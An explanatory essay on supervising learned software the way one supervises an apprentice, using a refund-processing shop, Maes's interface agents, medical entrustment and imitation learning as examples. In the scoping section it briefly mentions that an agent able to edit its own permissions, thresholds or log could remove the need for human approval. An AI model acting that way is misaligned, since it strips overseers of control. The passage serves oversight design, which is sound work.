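# Supervising a learned automated behaviour like an apprentice, and deciding when to stop

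## What apprenticeship-style supervision is and where the idea comes from

Apprenticeship-style supervision is a way of handing a task to software that has learned to do it. A person watches the first executions closely, corrects the ones that go wrong, keeps a record, and checks less as the record improves. The name comes from trades and professions in which newcomers work under a master's supervision before working alone. Researchers have applied the idea to software since the 1980s. The hard part is deciding when a good record under supervision justifies ending the supervision.

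Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a month. Its staff used to read each request, look up the order and decide whether to pay. The shop now has software that learned to make these decisions from the staff's past ones. Having an employee review one decision costs $2. A wrong decision, either paying a fraudulent claim or refusing an honest customer, costs the shop $50 on average.

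The shop is the delegator, the person or organisation that hands over the task and answers for the result. The supervisor is whoever checks the work. Here that is a customer service employee, though in a small business the delegator and the supervisor are often the same person. The shop has handed over a learned behaviour, which is a way of doing a task that software acquired from examples, feedback or instruction rather than from a fully written program. Because nobody at the shop wrote a rule for every kind of request, nobody can look up in advance what the software will do with an unusual one. An execution is one run of the behaviour on one case.

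Reliability is how often the behaviour does the task acceptably. Trust is the supervisor's willingness to rely on it without checking, and it is calibrated when it matches the behaviour's reliability. A supervisor who rereads every decision of software that errs once in ten thousand cases wastes nearly all of the $2 spent on each check. A supervisor who reads nothing when the software errs once in ten cases loses the shop $5 per request. In other settings, too much trust can be fatal. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft.

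### Levels of supervision and the working cycle

Supervision can take five forms, from the heaviest to the lightest:

1. Draft only. The software writes a proposed decision, and an employee decides the request and issues any refund, using the draft or ignoring it.
2. Approval before each action. The software proposes to refund $35 for a broken lamp and pays once an employee has approved.
3. Review of every action afterwards. The software pays the $35 at once, and an employee reads all of the day's decisions in the evening and reverses the mistakes.
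4. Review of a sample. An employee reads 50 of the month's 1,000 decisions, chosen at random.
5. Response to exceptions only. An employee looks at a decision when a customer complains or when the software flags a request as unusual.

The step from level 2 to level 3 is larger than it looks because, from level 3 on, a mistake reaches the customer before anyone has seen it. The shop can still pay a customer it wrongly refused, but it will seldom recover money it paid to a fraudster.

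Moving to a lighter level of supervision is called a promotion, and moving to a heavier one is called a demotion. Each level applies to a task, or to one kind of case within it, rather than to the software as a whole. For example, the shop might check only a sample of refunds under $30 but still approve each one above $300. Hospitals make a similar decision about trainees, which they call entrustment, and Utah has let software that renews prescriptions move through similar stages.

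The work follows the same cycle at every level. The software executes the task. The supervisor inspects the result, and preferably also the steps and information behind it, then corrects any errors in that case and, where possible, in the behaviour itself. The supervisor records the kind of case and whether the result needed changing. After some number of cases, the delegator reads the record and decides the next level, which may well be the same one. The most useful single figure in the record is the correction rate, the share of executions that the supervisor had to change or reject.

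Suppose each review costs $2 and each uncorrected error costs $50. In March the employee reviews all 1,000 decisions and changes 80 of them, a correction rate of 8%. The review costs $2,000 and prevents $4,000 in errors. By June the rate has fallen to 3%, so the review prevents only $1,500 in errors and costs more than it saves. The break-even rate is 4%, or $2 divided by $50. These figures are reliable only if the employee catches every mistake and July's requests resemble June's, and the shop doesn't know whether either is true.

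The shop could avoid the cycle by testing the software once before release, say on 500 old requests for which it knows the right answers. This test costs little and harms no customer, so the shop should run it. But old requests don't include new product lines or new kinds of fraud, and the test yields no more information after the day of release. The shop could instead approve every action for ever. That would keep producing information, but it would cost $24,000 a year and save only the labour of working out a first answer. Apprenticeship-style supervision spends most of the reviewing money early, when the shop knows least about the software. However, it requires the shop to judge repeatedly whether the evidence is sufficient, whereas a release test requires that judgement once and permanent approval doesn't require it at all.

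### The learning apprentices

Computer scientists took up the word "apprentice" for programs that learned from their users. The expert systems of the time gave advice from a store of rules that specialists had to write by hand, and Tom Mitchell and his co-workers wanted to get the rules from users instead. *LEAP* (Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg, 1985) described a program that advised engineers on the design of integrated circuits. An engineer could accept the program's suggestion for the next step or replace it with a different one, and the program analysed the replacement to form a new rule for later designs. *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85* (Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins) reviewed the 31 machine-learning papers at a leading AI conference that year and listed learning apprentices among the areas receiving the most attention.

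Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University later built CAP, an assistant for managing a meeting calendar. A secretary there used it in daily work from June 1991. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes CAP.

Lieberman and Maulsby (1996), who described the user as a coach and the computer as a trainee, reported an experiment that bears on how much of the teaching should come before the work and how much during it. A researcher hidden behind a screen played a learning program called Turvy, and users taught it to write headings for 18 bibliography entries. Four entries served as examples. Turvy did nearly all the edits on the other 14 and made four mistakes on average, which the users corrected. In one entry, Turvy picked out only "Lehn" from the author name "van Lehn" until the user objected. Lieberman and Maulsby concluded that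 teaching is much easier when users deal with such special cases as they turn up, and that long instructions meant to anticipate them are best discouraged. Because a person played the program, the experiment is evidence about how people teach, not about what software of the time could learn. It still supports correcting early executions over trying to specify everything first.

### Maes's agents and their two thresholds

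Pattie Maes, at the MIT Media Laboratory, moved from programs that only suggest to programs that also act. In *Learning Interface Agents* (1993), Maes and Kozierok presented a "mail clerk" that sorted email and a calendar manager that dealt with meeting invitations. They called these programs interface agents because each helps a user with another application. They gave the agents very little knowledge in advance, modelling them on a personal assistant who is not much use in the first weeks.

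The agents learned by imitating the user, from feedback, and from examples the user made up. To imitate the user, the mail clerk stored a description of each message (sender, recipients, subject keywords and so on) together with what the user did with it. For a new message, it found the most similar stored ones, for example five, and predicted the action they best supported. Features that had gone with particular actions in the past counted for more in the comparison. When the user ignored a suggestion, or marked an automated action as one not to repeat, the agent could store the right action as a new example. The user could also teach the mail clerk to file everything from a sender in a particular folder by dragging a made-up message there with only the sender filled in.

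With each prediction the agent computed a confidence:

confidence = (1 − (d_same / n_same) / (d_other / n_other)) × (n_total / N)

N is the number of stored situations consulted. Of those within a fixed maximum distance of the new case, n_same have the predicted action and n_other have a different one (the formula uses 1 if there are none). Their sum is n_total. d_same and d_other are the distances from the new case to the nearest situation of each kind. If the result is negative, it is set to zero.

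Suppose the agent consults five stored messages and all five are close to the new one. The user filed four of them under "Projects", the nearest at distance 0.4, and deleted one, at distance 0.5. The first factor is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8, the second is 1, and the confidence is 0.8. If only three of the five are close, two filed and one deleted at the same distances, both factors fall, the first to 0.6 and the second to 3/5, and the confidence drops to 0.36.

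The user set two confidence thresholds. Below the lower one, "tell-me", the agent stayed silent. Between the two, it offered a suggestion, which the user could accept or ignore. Above the higher one, "do-it", it acted without asking and kept a list of its actions for the user to inspect. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, the agent in the example files the first message and only makes a suggestion about the second. Users could set separate thresholds for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse. Microsoft's Lumière project later had a similar "volume control", which, according to *Making Agents Less Annoying*, let users change the probability at which the program offered help.

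Between the thresholds, the user approves each action beforehand. Above them, the user reviews actions afterwards, provided that they read the list. The agent sorts each case by its own confidence estimate, which is based on how close the remembered examples are to the current case and how much they agree. This estimate need not match the frequency of correct predictions, so a confidence of 0.8 does not mean that the agent is right eight times in ten. As a partial remedy, Maes and Kozierok proposed showing users a plot of past right and wrong predictions against confidence to help them set the thresholds. In their tests, seven calendar agents worked through several months' worth of meeting problems and came to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. However, the users were simulated, and Maes and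 Kozierok expected the inconsistencies of real people to slow the learning.

### The dispute over control and responsibility

Maes and Kozierok argued that giving users an agent that is sophisticated and autonomous from the start leaves them feeling a loss of control and understanding. If the agent's abilities grow slowly, users have time to form an idea of how it makes decisions, and the agent can help by showing the past cases behind a suggestion. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time," Maes said in a 1995 interview with *Wired* that Elon University keeps in a database of predictions.

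This explains why trust would grow gradually, but the trust would not necessarily match the agent's reliability. *Agents*, Brandeis University's lecture notes on Maes's 1994 article, describes the problem of trust as how to guarantee that the user "feels comfortable delegating tasks to an agent", but people can grow comfortable with an unreliable agent if its mistakes are hard to see.

Maes and Kozierok credited the point about lost control to Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who became the best-known critic of agents. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which users act on visible objects and see the effect at once. He and Maes debated in public twice in 1997, and Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, printed excerpts. He argued for predictability because people in cockpits and nuclear control rooms who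 are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped. He cared still more about responsibility, and argued that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" encourages people to hold the computer responsible when a programmer or an operator caused the failure. He gave the example of his own autofocus camera. A colleague had photographed the debate with it, and nearly every picture was blurred because the colleague did not know that the camera focused on whatever was at the centre of the frame. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining this, and gave the rest to the colleague and the manufacturer.

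Maes answered that people who delegate give up control only over details; a car owner does not tell the mechanic how to do the repair. She also said that she worked on tasks where an error does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because agents that are always right would be very hard to make. That defence does not apply to the refund shop, where an error costs $50. She agreed that people should answer for their agents. Her written statement for the debate, in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), seems to differ, since it contrasts delegation with "taking responsibility for every move the computer makes". The two remarks are compatible if the delegator answers for the result without having chosen each step, as a manager does for staff. But that arrangement is acceptable only if the delegator can check the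 work, and on this point Shneiderman had the stronger argument. He asked the builders of agents to show users what was happening so that they could supervise, and complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision among its topics. According to Krishna's *Discussion #1*, a set of seminar slides from 2023, he later dropped the assumption that more automation must mean less human control.

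Agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, have made the practice common again. Maes's mail program knew almost nothing at first, so it could not take over much before its user had seen it at work. An agent built on a language model can attempt the whole task at once, and in fluent prose, which is close to the situation that Maes warned against in 1993. The person delegating now has to make the handover gradual, because the agent's slow learning no longer does so. Maes is still optimistic about personal automation, but in an interview with Rogers in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she called the engineers of the new agents "extremely naive" about how people and computers interact, and said that misplaced confidence leads users to trust answers that they should not.

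## Human apprenticeship as a model, and where it does not fit

People handed over work gradually long before software existed, and education researchers have described how they do it. Medicine has an especially developed version, with written task descriptions, defined levels of supervision and tens of thousands of recorded judgements of trainees. Much of this carries over to a learned behaviour. However, hospitals draw wide conclusions about a trainee from fairly few observed cases, which they can do because of facts about people that may not be true of software.

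### Cognitive apprenticeship

A tailor's apprentice watches the master, sews parts of a garment, and takes on more of the work until they can make a whole garment alone. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an American Federation of Teachers article for schoolteachers, lists four aspects of this kind of teaching. Modelling means showing how to do the task. Scaffolding is the support the master gives while the apprentice works, ranging from doing nearly everything to giving an occasional hint. Fading means gradually removing that support. Coaching continues throughout the apprenticeship and includes choosing tasks, giving feedback and diagnosing weaknesses.

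In the late 1980s, Collins, Brown and Newman's *Cognitive Apprenticeship* proposed teaching reading, writing and mathematics in this way. They saw that this would be difficult because a pupil's reading is invisible. A crooked seam shows a master tailor fairly plainly what went wrong, but a teacher who hears a wrong answer can't tell which step failed. Their method therefore requires both teacher and pupil to think aloud while doing the task, so that each can follow the other's reasoning.

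Their leading example is reciprocal teaching, a method that Palincsar and Brown developed for poor readers. Teacher and pupils silently read a paragraph. Whoever is playing the teacher then asks a question about it, summarises it, and clears up a difficulty or predicts what comes next. The real teacher goes first. When a pupil takes over and can't think of a question, the teacher suggests starting with "why". If that doesn't help, she suggests a "why" question about the character in the story. If that fails too, she writes one herself and asks the pupil to reword it. The teacher helps less as the pupil improves. In a pilot study, comprehension scores rose from 15% to 85% after about 20 sessions. Six months later the pupils scored 60%, and a single session brought them back to 85%.

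The employee who reviews refund decisions has the same problem as the reading teacher. The software may answer "refuse" because it read the order correctly, or because it misread the delivery date and happened to be right. The answer looks the same in both cases, so an employee who wants to correct the behaviour, and not just the one decision, needs to see more than the answer.

### Entrustment in medicine

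Medical educators have built a formal system on the same idea of fading support. Its basic unit, which dates from 2005, is the entrustable professional activity, a piece of work such as "managing patients with cataract" that a hospital can hand over completely once a trainee has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, by ten Cate and Taylor, explains how to write one. The activity must be a task rather than a competency, such as good communication, which describes a person. It must also be a real contribution to care, and their informal test for this is that nobody has to check the work again. By that test, a student nurse who records a patient's temperature without a second check has been trusted with a very small activity, while a student who proposes a diagnosis that a doctor always reviews is only practising.

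A full description of a task has eight parts. The first four are its title, its exact contents and limits, the risks if it goes wrong, and the most relevant areas of competence. The other four are the knowledge and experience required, the evidence that will support the decision, the level of supervision expected at each stage of training, and the period after which the permission lapses if the trainee doesn't practise. The limits matter because competence depends partly on the setting. Ten Cate and Taylor describe a resident, a doctor in specialist training, whom a general hospital has cleared to manage complex births alone. This resident may need close supervision again for a while after moving to a referral centre that receives only the most complicated patients. Similarly, if the refund shop tests its software on lamps and then starts selling furniture, the software may need close supervision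 again.

The usual scale has five levels. The right-hand column below gives the closest arrangement for software, and the match is rough.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Closest arrangement for software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch, without doing the task | Draft only, with the employee ignoring the draft |
| 2 | Do the task with the supervisor in the room, ready to step in | Approval before each action |
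| 3 | Do the task with the supervisor elsewhere but quickly available | Review of every action afterwards, or of a sample |
| 4 | Do the task unsupervised | Response to exceptions only |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | None; the software would be checking other software |

The match is worst at level 3, where a doctor down the corridor comes when the trainee calls. The patient's safety therefore depends on the trainee noticing trouble. Reviewing the software's actions afterwards doesn't require the software to detect problems, but it comes too late to stop a payment. The scale also varies between institutions. The American Board of Surgery's *CCC Guide*, written for the committees that judge trainees, uses four levels: limited participation, direct supervision, indirect supervision and practice ready.

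Trainees move along the scale through two kinds of decision, which Jonker, Klasen and colleagues (2024), in *Entrustment with health care tasks*, call ad hoc and summative. An ad hoc decision covers one patient on one occasion, such as when a supervisor tells a resident to admit a patient and report in the morning. The supervisor may never put the reasons into words. In a summative decision, a team reviews collected evidence and gives the trainee a standing permission. The distinction is useful outside hospitals. A shop employee who stops reading the software's decisions during a busy week has made an ad hoc decision, which becomes a standing permission that nobody deliberately gave if it is never revisited.

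For a summative decision, ten Cate and Taylor want several kinds of evidence. For most of its smaller activities, the medical school in Utrecht requires two recent satisfactory observations and two recent satisfactory discussions before a student moves to indirect supervision. In the discussion, the supervisor asks what the student would do with an unusual patient or an unexpected complication, which extends the evidence to cases that haven't come up. Fixed numbers can mislead, though. In gastroenterology, the rule for independence was 140 supervised colonoscopies, but a study of trainees found that it took 500 before all of them succeeded 90% of the time. Charts of each trainee's learning curve are one alternative to a common quota. Ten Cate and Taylor treat the numbers as guidelines and leave the decision to the committee's judgement. They also warn that struggling trainees are promoted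 by default when there is little evidence for holding them back. The default should instead be to withhold promotion, to protect patients and, in the shop's case, customers.

The committee judges more than skill. Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, describe five grounds for trusting a trainee: agency (acting on a need without being told), reliability, integrity, capability and humility. Reliability here means conscientious and predictable conduct, which is broader than the success rate it refers to elsewhere in this discussion. Integrity includes telling the truth about what one did. At level 3, a highly skilled resident who hides mistakes is more dangerous than a less skilled one who reports them. Humility means knowing one's limits and asking for help. It is especially important because the supervisor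 is still there to step in, but can only do so effectively if the trainee calls in time.

Gin and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of trust. Presumptive trust rests on credentials alone, initial trust on first impressions, and grounded trust on accumulated experience with the person. A software vendor's test scores can support only presumptive trust, and a good demonstration adds an initial impression. Grounded trust begins with the shop's own record.

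Even grounded trust can expire. Some skills need practice every week or month, while others survive a few years of neglect. Surgical programme directors report a marked loss of skill in residents who return from research posts, which usually last one to three years. A doctor whose permission has lapsed can give up the activity or work under supervision until others trust them again. (Supervisors who stop doing a task themselves may lose skill as well.)

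### Do supervisors' decisions match trainees' readiness?

These arrangements are worth copying only if supervisors can tell when a trainee is ready and act on it. US surgery has a good deal of data on this. After an operation, the resident and the attending surgeon, who is fully qualified and responsible for the case, can both submit ratings through a phone app called SIMPL. They rate the resident's performance on a five-grade scale, with "practice ready" and "exceptional" as the top two grades, and how much the attending helped, from "show and tell" through "active help" and "passive help" to "supervision only".

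*Resident and Fellow Performance and Supervision in Surgical Oncology Procedures* (Underwood, Balch and colleagues) analysed 4,907 cancer-related operations by residents in their fourth or fifth year, from a dataset covering 103 training programmes. When attendings rated a resident's performance as good enough for independent practice, they reported supervising without helping in 21% of cases and helping in the other 79%. These figures probably overstate how much attendings over-supervised, because they had to decide how much to help before they knew how the operation would go, and their help may have improved the performance they then rated.

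*SIMPL data, complex procedures* (Dann, Picart and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,694 evaluations of final-year residents performing weight-loss operations and operations around the oesophagus and stomach. Attendings rated the residents competent in 35.8% of evaluations but reported "meaningful autonomy" in 46.2%, so residents had autonomy more often than they were ready for independence. This differs from the result of Underwood and colleagues, who studied other operations, mostly because Dann and colleagues counted passive help as meaningful autonomy, while Underwood and colleagues looked only at supervision without help. Both results are what one would expect if surgeons let residents take the lead fairly early but are slow to withdraw the last of their help.

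Other influences on these decisions are harder to defend. In Dann and colleagues' data, the training programme accounted for about a third of the variation in autonomy, while the difficulty of the case made no significant difference. Some programmes may teach better, though, and the ratings were voluntary, with a median of two per resident. In *Resident Operative Autonomy and Attending Verbal Feedback*, Filiberto, Abbott and colleagues (2023) subtracted the performance score from the autonomy score for each of 2,683 operations in 54 programmes. Autonomy rose with performance, as it should, but men received more autonomy relative to their performance than women did. Attendings gave both groups about the same autonomy, although they rated men as "inexperienced with procedure" in 18% of cases and women in 12%.

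Practice also differs between countries. According to *Changing Autonomy in Operative Experience Through UK General Surgery Training*, final-year trainees in the UK did 56.5% of their groin hernia repairs unsupervised. At one US centre, about 40% of the teaching surgeons said trainees were not capable of doing this operation independently at any stage. The UK's longer training may explain part of the gap.

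If supervisors often keep control too long, the operations they do hand over should go well, and mostly they do. In *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022) used records of 1.3 million operations at US Veterans Affairs hospitals. They matched 101,130 operations by residents without an attending scrubbed in (washed and gowned to take part) with similar operations by attendings alone. They found no difference in deaths or complications within 30 days, and none when they compared residents working alone with residents assisted by an attending. The question is still open, because other analyses of Veterans Affairs records have linked a scrubbed attending to fewer deaths.

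British data show why such comparisons are difficult. Goh, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, followed 24,523 patients aged 60 or over. Patients of unsupervised residents died about as often as those of supervised residents, and fewer needed another operation (1.7% against 3.3%). Supervision by a consultant, the British equivalent of an attending, is unlikely to have doubled the rate of repeat surgery. More likely, consultants let the residents they trusted operate alone on the patients they worried about least. Only 11.1% of unsupervised residents' patients were in the second most severe class of general illness, against 15.8% of supervised residents' patients. Goh and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but adjustment cannot capture everything a consultant notices at the bedside.

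These studies suggest that experienced supervisors can pick cases that selected trainees handle safely, but that their decisions also depend on things unrelated to readiness, such as the hospital and the trainee's sex. They also tend to supervise for too long. This is harmful in medicine, because residents who never operate alone must do so for the first time after they graduate. *Graded autonomy and grounded self-determination in health professions education* (Chen, Ladenheim and colleagues, 2024) counts too much supervision as a harm to learning. *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?* (Lazar, Lin and Johnson, 2026) attributes part of the problem to legal limits and to paperwork, which, together with other computer records, takes about 30% of a resident's 80-hour week. One of medicine's main reasons for ending supervision early doesn't apply to the refund software, because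 it doesn't need to work alone to mature. If the shop keeps checking it for too long, it wastes only the money spent on reviewing.

### Entrustment applied to AI tools

In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) apply the concept directly to AI tools used in the education of health professionals, such as those that screen medical school applications or judge the quality of teachers' feedback. They propose that educators first name the task and then assess the tool's ability (competence to do the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). Educators would then use an entrustment scale made for AI to decide how large a part the tool should play.

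Ability carries over easily, since the shop can count correct decisions. Integrity carries over in part. If the software writes that it refused a claim because the parcel arrived in March, an employee can check the delivery date. Benevolence is much harder to assess. In their 2024 chapter, Gin and his co-authors treat it as the quality that separates trusting someone from betting on them, because a bettor can estimate ability and integrity but doesn't rely on good intentions. Even if software can have good intentions, the shop can't observe them. The shop can ask what the software learned to aim for and who gains from its decisions. A vendor that earns a share of every refund avoided has a reason to supply software that refuses honest customers. Gin and his co-authors raise a similar worry about tools shaped by commercial motives.

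The three qualities do not include humility as a separate quality, though the 2024 chapter had made it central to trusting trainees. This is a weakness in practice because the lightest level of supervision relies heavily on the software to flag cases it can't handle. The proposal is conceptual, and it is not known whether committees that use it would make better decisions.

### Testing the analogy premise by premise

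A committee that has watched a resident remove 30 gallbladders will let that resident operate on patients unlike any of the 30. The committee can reasonably generalize from those operations because it knows a great deal else about the resident. In doing so, it relies on four premises, usually without stating them.

**People share background knowledge.** Nobody tests whether a resident knows that a patient who is allergic to latex will still be allergic the next day. A new shop employee who handles 50 requests correctly will also see that a claim for a $3,500 lamp is probably a typing error for $35. Modern software often has such knowledge, and language models have a lot of it, but 50 correct decisions are weaker evidence of it in software than in a person. People with advanced abilities nearly always have the simple ones too, whereas software can write a faultless letter in legal English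 and then miscount the days in a 30-day return period. The shop therefore has to test the software on related cases that it would take for granted with an employee.

**People fail in familiar ways.** Trainees slow down, look worried and make most of their mistakes on cases that experienced colleagues also find hard, so a supervisor knows where to look. Suppose that 100 of the month's 1,000 refund requests look difficult, and that an employee checks only those, at $2 each. A human trainee who makes 30 mistakes might make 24 of them among the 100, so a $200 review prevents $1,200 in losses. If the software also makes 30 mistakes but spreads them evenly, the same review catches three and prevents $150 in losses, less than it cost. The employee's sense of which cases are difficult no longer helps to find the mistakes. Of the assumptions in the apprenticeship model, a supervisor should be most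 cautious about assuming that it will.

**An apprentice stays the same person.** The resident who earned a permission on Friday is the one who uses it on Monday, but a vendor can replace the shop's software overnight under the same name. Suppose it does so in mid-June. The old version needed correction in 1% of its 500 decisions, and the new one needs it in 5% of its 500. June's record shows 3%, below the 4% at which review pays for itself, so the shop reduces review even though the version now running is above that threshold. An unchanged version, however, is steadier than any person, because it doesn't tire or lose skills through disuse. The premise can therefore hold better for software than for people, provided that the shop controls the updates and records the version number beside every decision. Permissions should still have expiry dates, because the customers and the frauds change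 even when the software doesn't.

Software is also harder to treat as one person because it can be copied. If 40 shops run identical software, they can pool their records and learn about it 40 times as fast, which no hospital can do with a resident. But the copies also share every weakness, so a fraudster who finds wording that wins a false $50 claim can use it in all 40 shops on the same afternoon. Forty human employees would have responded differently from one another, and some would have become suspicious.

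**People bear the consequences.** A resident who harms a patient through carelessness may lose a reputation or a career, and so has reason to be careful when nobody is looking and to ask for help. The shop can withdraw its software after a bad month, but it would be unwise to count on that prospect making the software careful in the way it makes an employee careful. Designers can penalise errors during training, but the shop would need separate evidence that the resulting behaviour holds up without supervision. A bad refund decision harms the customer and the shop. A contract can move some of the cost to the vendor, which gives someone there a reason to be careful.

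Of the four premises, the shop can secure only sameness by its own effort. Shared knowledge holds in part and has to be tested, it is unsafe to assume that failures will be familiar, and personal consequences have no dependable equivalent. A given number of good executions therefore justifies a narrower permission for software than for a trainee, limited to the version that was supervised and the kinds of request it carried out.

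### Where software is easier to supervise

However, a supervisor of software can collect evidence that a surgeon supervising residents can't. Residents' app ratings exist only when somebody remembers to submit them, but the shop can log every execution, including the request, the records the software consulted, the decision and the time. No employee chooses which cases are logged, so the log includes bad days unless someone deletes the entries.

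An employee at the shop can also resubmit an earlier request after a correction and see whether the decision changes. Oliver and colleagues needed more than 100,000 matched pairs of operations because the same operation cannot be repeated on the same patient. Changing a single detail is even more informative. The employee can submit one request under two customers' names and compare the answers, whereas Filiberto and colleagues could not have a man and a woman perform the same operation on the same patient. Some software gives varying answers to identical requests, so the employee should run each version several times. Collins and colleagues recommended a similar comparison for pupils, who compared recordings of their own work with an expert's.

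Practice cases for software are almost free. Each of those 500 colonoscopies needed a patient, whereas the software can decide 500 invented requests in an afternoon without paying out a dollar. The supervisor can also choose the cases. In traditional apprenticeship, the learner gets whatever tasks the job requires, which Collins and colleagues called one of its great inefficiencies. A shop that sees two forged receipts a year can give its software 200 in a morning, although the range of forgeries will be limited by the imagination of the person who writes them.

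## Setting the scope and supervising the first executions

Before the refund software handles a live request, the shop has to decide which tasks to hand over, how closely to supervise each one, and who will notice when one goes wrong. These choices limit what the shop can learn later. If its records mix different kinds of work, they won't show which kinds the software does well.

### Dividing the work into tasks

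Handling a refund involves several tasks. The software reads the message, finds the order, decides whether the claim meets the shop's rules, pays the refund, and writes to the customer. It may be excellent at finding orders but poor at spotting altered receipts, and a combined correction rate of 3% would not show the difference.

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), a proposed design for companies that use AI agents, assigns trust to each skill rather than to the agent as a whole. In its example, a sales agent judges on its own whether an enquiry is worth pursuing, but only drafts its side of a contract negotiation, even within the same call. Each skill has one of four levels. At "shadow" the agent only drafts, at "assist" it needs approval before each action, at "autonomous-sampled" a sample of its actions is reviewed, and at "full" it acts freely, subject to a later audit.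 The scale has no level for reviewing every action afterwards, which is useful when actions are easy to reverse. Only a human can raise a skill's level, and the agents cannot write to the field that stores it. This is a position paper, and Larsen and Moghaddam say that nobody has yet compared the design with the alternatives.

Splitting the work into narrower tasks makes each task's record more informative but also shorter. If the shop separates five reasons for a refund and four price bands, it has 20 kinds of request, with an average of 50 cases a month each. An error rate of 2% would mean an average of one error a month per kind, and 4% would mean two, so it would take many months to tell the rates apart. The shop should therefore divide the work where the causes or costs of errors differ. Claims about lamps and vases can probably share a record, but late parcels and damage should have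 separate ones, because claims about late parcels depend on a date in the courier's records and claims about damage depend on judging a photograph.

Larsen and Moghaddam advise starting with one workflow that already has a named owner, and practising the switch back to the old way of working before extending the software to a second workflow. Late parcels would suit the shop well because the employee can check the software's answers independently on the courier's tracking page.

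### Choosing the starting level

The starting level depends on how much harm a wrong action can do, whether anyone can undo it, and how soon the error shows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mainly uses the first two criteria. In its scheme, an agent can take low-risk, reversible actions, such as reading files, without asking. It notifies the user of medium-risk actions and allows perhaps 30 seconds to cancel, and it waits for approval before doing anything irreversible or expensive.

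But a reversible action is as bad as an irreversible one if nobody notices the mistake. An honest customer will often complain within days if the software refuses their claim, but a fraudster will never report that the software paid them by mistake.

| Task | Possible harm | Can the shop undo it? | When an error shows | Starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort requests by reason | Short delay | Yes | Same day | Review of every action afterwards |
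| Refuse a claim of up to $300 | Lost customer | Usually, by paying late | Days later, or never | Approval before each action |
| Pay a claim of up to $300 | Lost money | Seldom | Perhaps never | Approval before each action |
| Decide a claim above $300 | Larger loss | Seldom | Perhaps never | Draft only |

For payments, approval beforehand is better than review afterwards. Either way, the employee reads the same decision at a cost of $2, and the only added drawback of approval is that the customer waits. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents help scientists run computations, and approval is the default there too. Agents can edit files in the user's project without asking, but need confirmation to submit a job or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory. The platform's developers have not yet moved any class of action to full autonomy.

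For the large claims, the employee should decide before opening the draft, so that the draft cannot sway the decision and each disagreement between the two is informative.

Some actions stay out of scope however good the record becomes. For the refund shop, these might be:

- changing the software's own permissions, thresholds or log
- sending a refund to a card other than the one that paid for the order
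- answering a legal threat or a claim of injury
- closing a customer's account for suspected fraud

The first item is easy to forget. *PegasusAI Studio* gives it as the reason for always asking about files outside the project, since an agent that can edit its own settings can remove the need for approval. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) separates exclusion from approval by putting an agent's checks in a fixed order. The agent first rules out actions that no human approval could permit. It then escalates those that an authorised person could permit, asks the customer for missing facts, and asks for the customer's consent where an action needs it. It acts only after these checks. A hurried employee therefore can't approve a refund to a stranger's card, because the request never reaches them.

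### Who decides when to step in

An employee who approves every refund can check each decision. This is harder when a task has many steps, or when there is more work than one person can read. In those cases, either the supervisor watches and interrupts, or the software stops and asks. Researchers have tried both, mostly with robots and cars, in interactive imitation learning, where a program learns by copying a person who can correct it while it works.

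They began from a weakness of learning by demonstration alone. Suppose the software learns from recordings of skilled employees, who almost never open the wrong customer's order. If the software opens the wrong one, nothing in the recordings covers the situation, so it may carry on, find no lamp in the order, and refuse an honest claim. Another hundred recordings would not help much, because those employees would rarely make that mistake either. A single correction at that point ("the name doesn't match, go back") teaches the software what to do.

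Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put numbers on this. If a program errs with probability ε at each step in the situations an expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes. With ε at 1% and 20 steps, that is up to four mistakes per case. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the program act, asks the expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, adds the answers to all the earlier data, and retrains. After enough rounds the extra cost is at most about

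u × T × ε

plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When u is 1, the 20-step case has about 0.2 mistakes instead of four.

The advantage depends on u being small, meaning that an expert could soon recover from a mistake. If one wrong step ruins everything after it, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method of querying an expert beats plain demonstrations. In the shop, the software can learn to recover from wrongly opening an order but not from paying a fraudster, which is another reason to approve payments beforehand.

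#### The supervisor interrupts

In DAgger, the expert supplies the right action without fully controlling the machine, which is awkward for a person at a steering wheel. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the human decide when to take control. The program drives until the human sees it getting into danger and takes the wheel. The human then steers back to safety and returns control with a button. The program learns only from these recoveries and an initial set of demonstrations.

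Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car weaving between simulated parked cars. The program that learned from demonstrations alone collided once and left the road six times. The DAgger program collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger program did neither. The test drives were short, and Kelly and colleagues treat these figures as a reason for further testing, not as proof.

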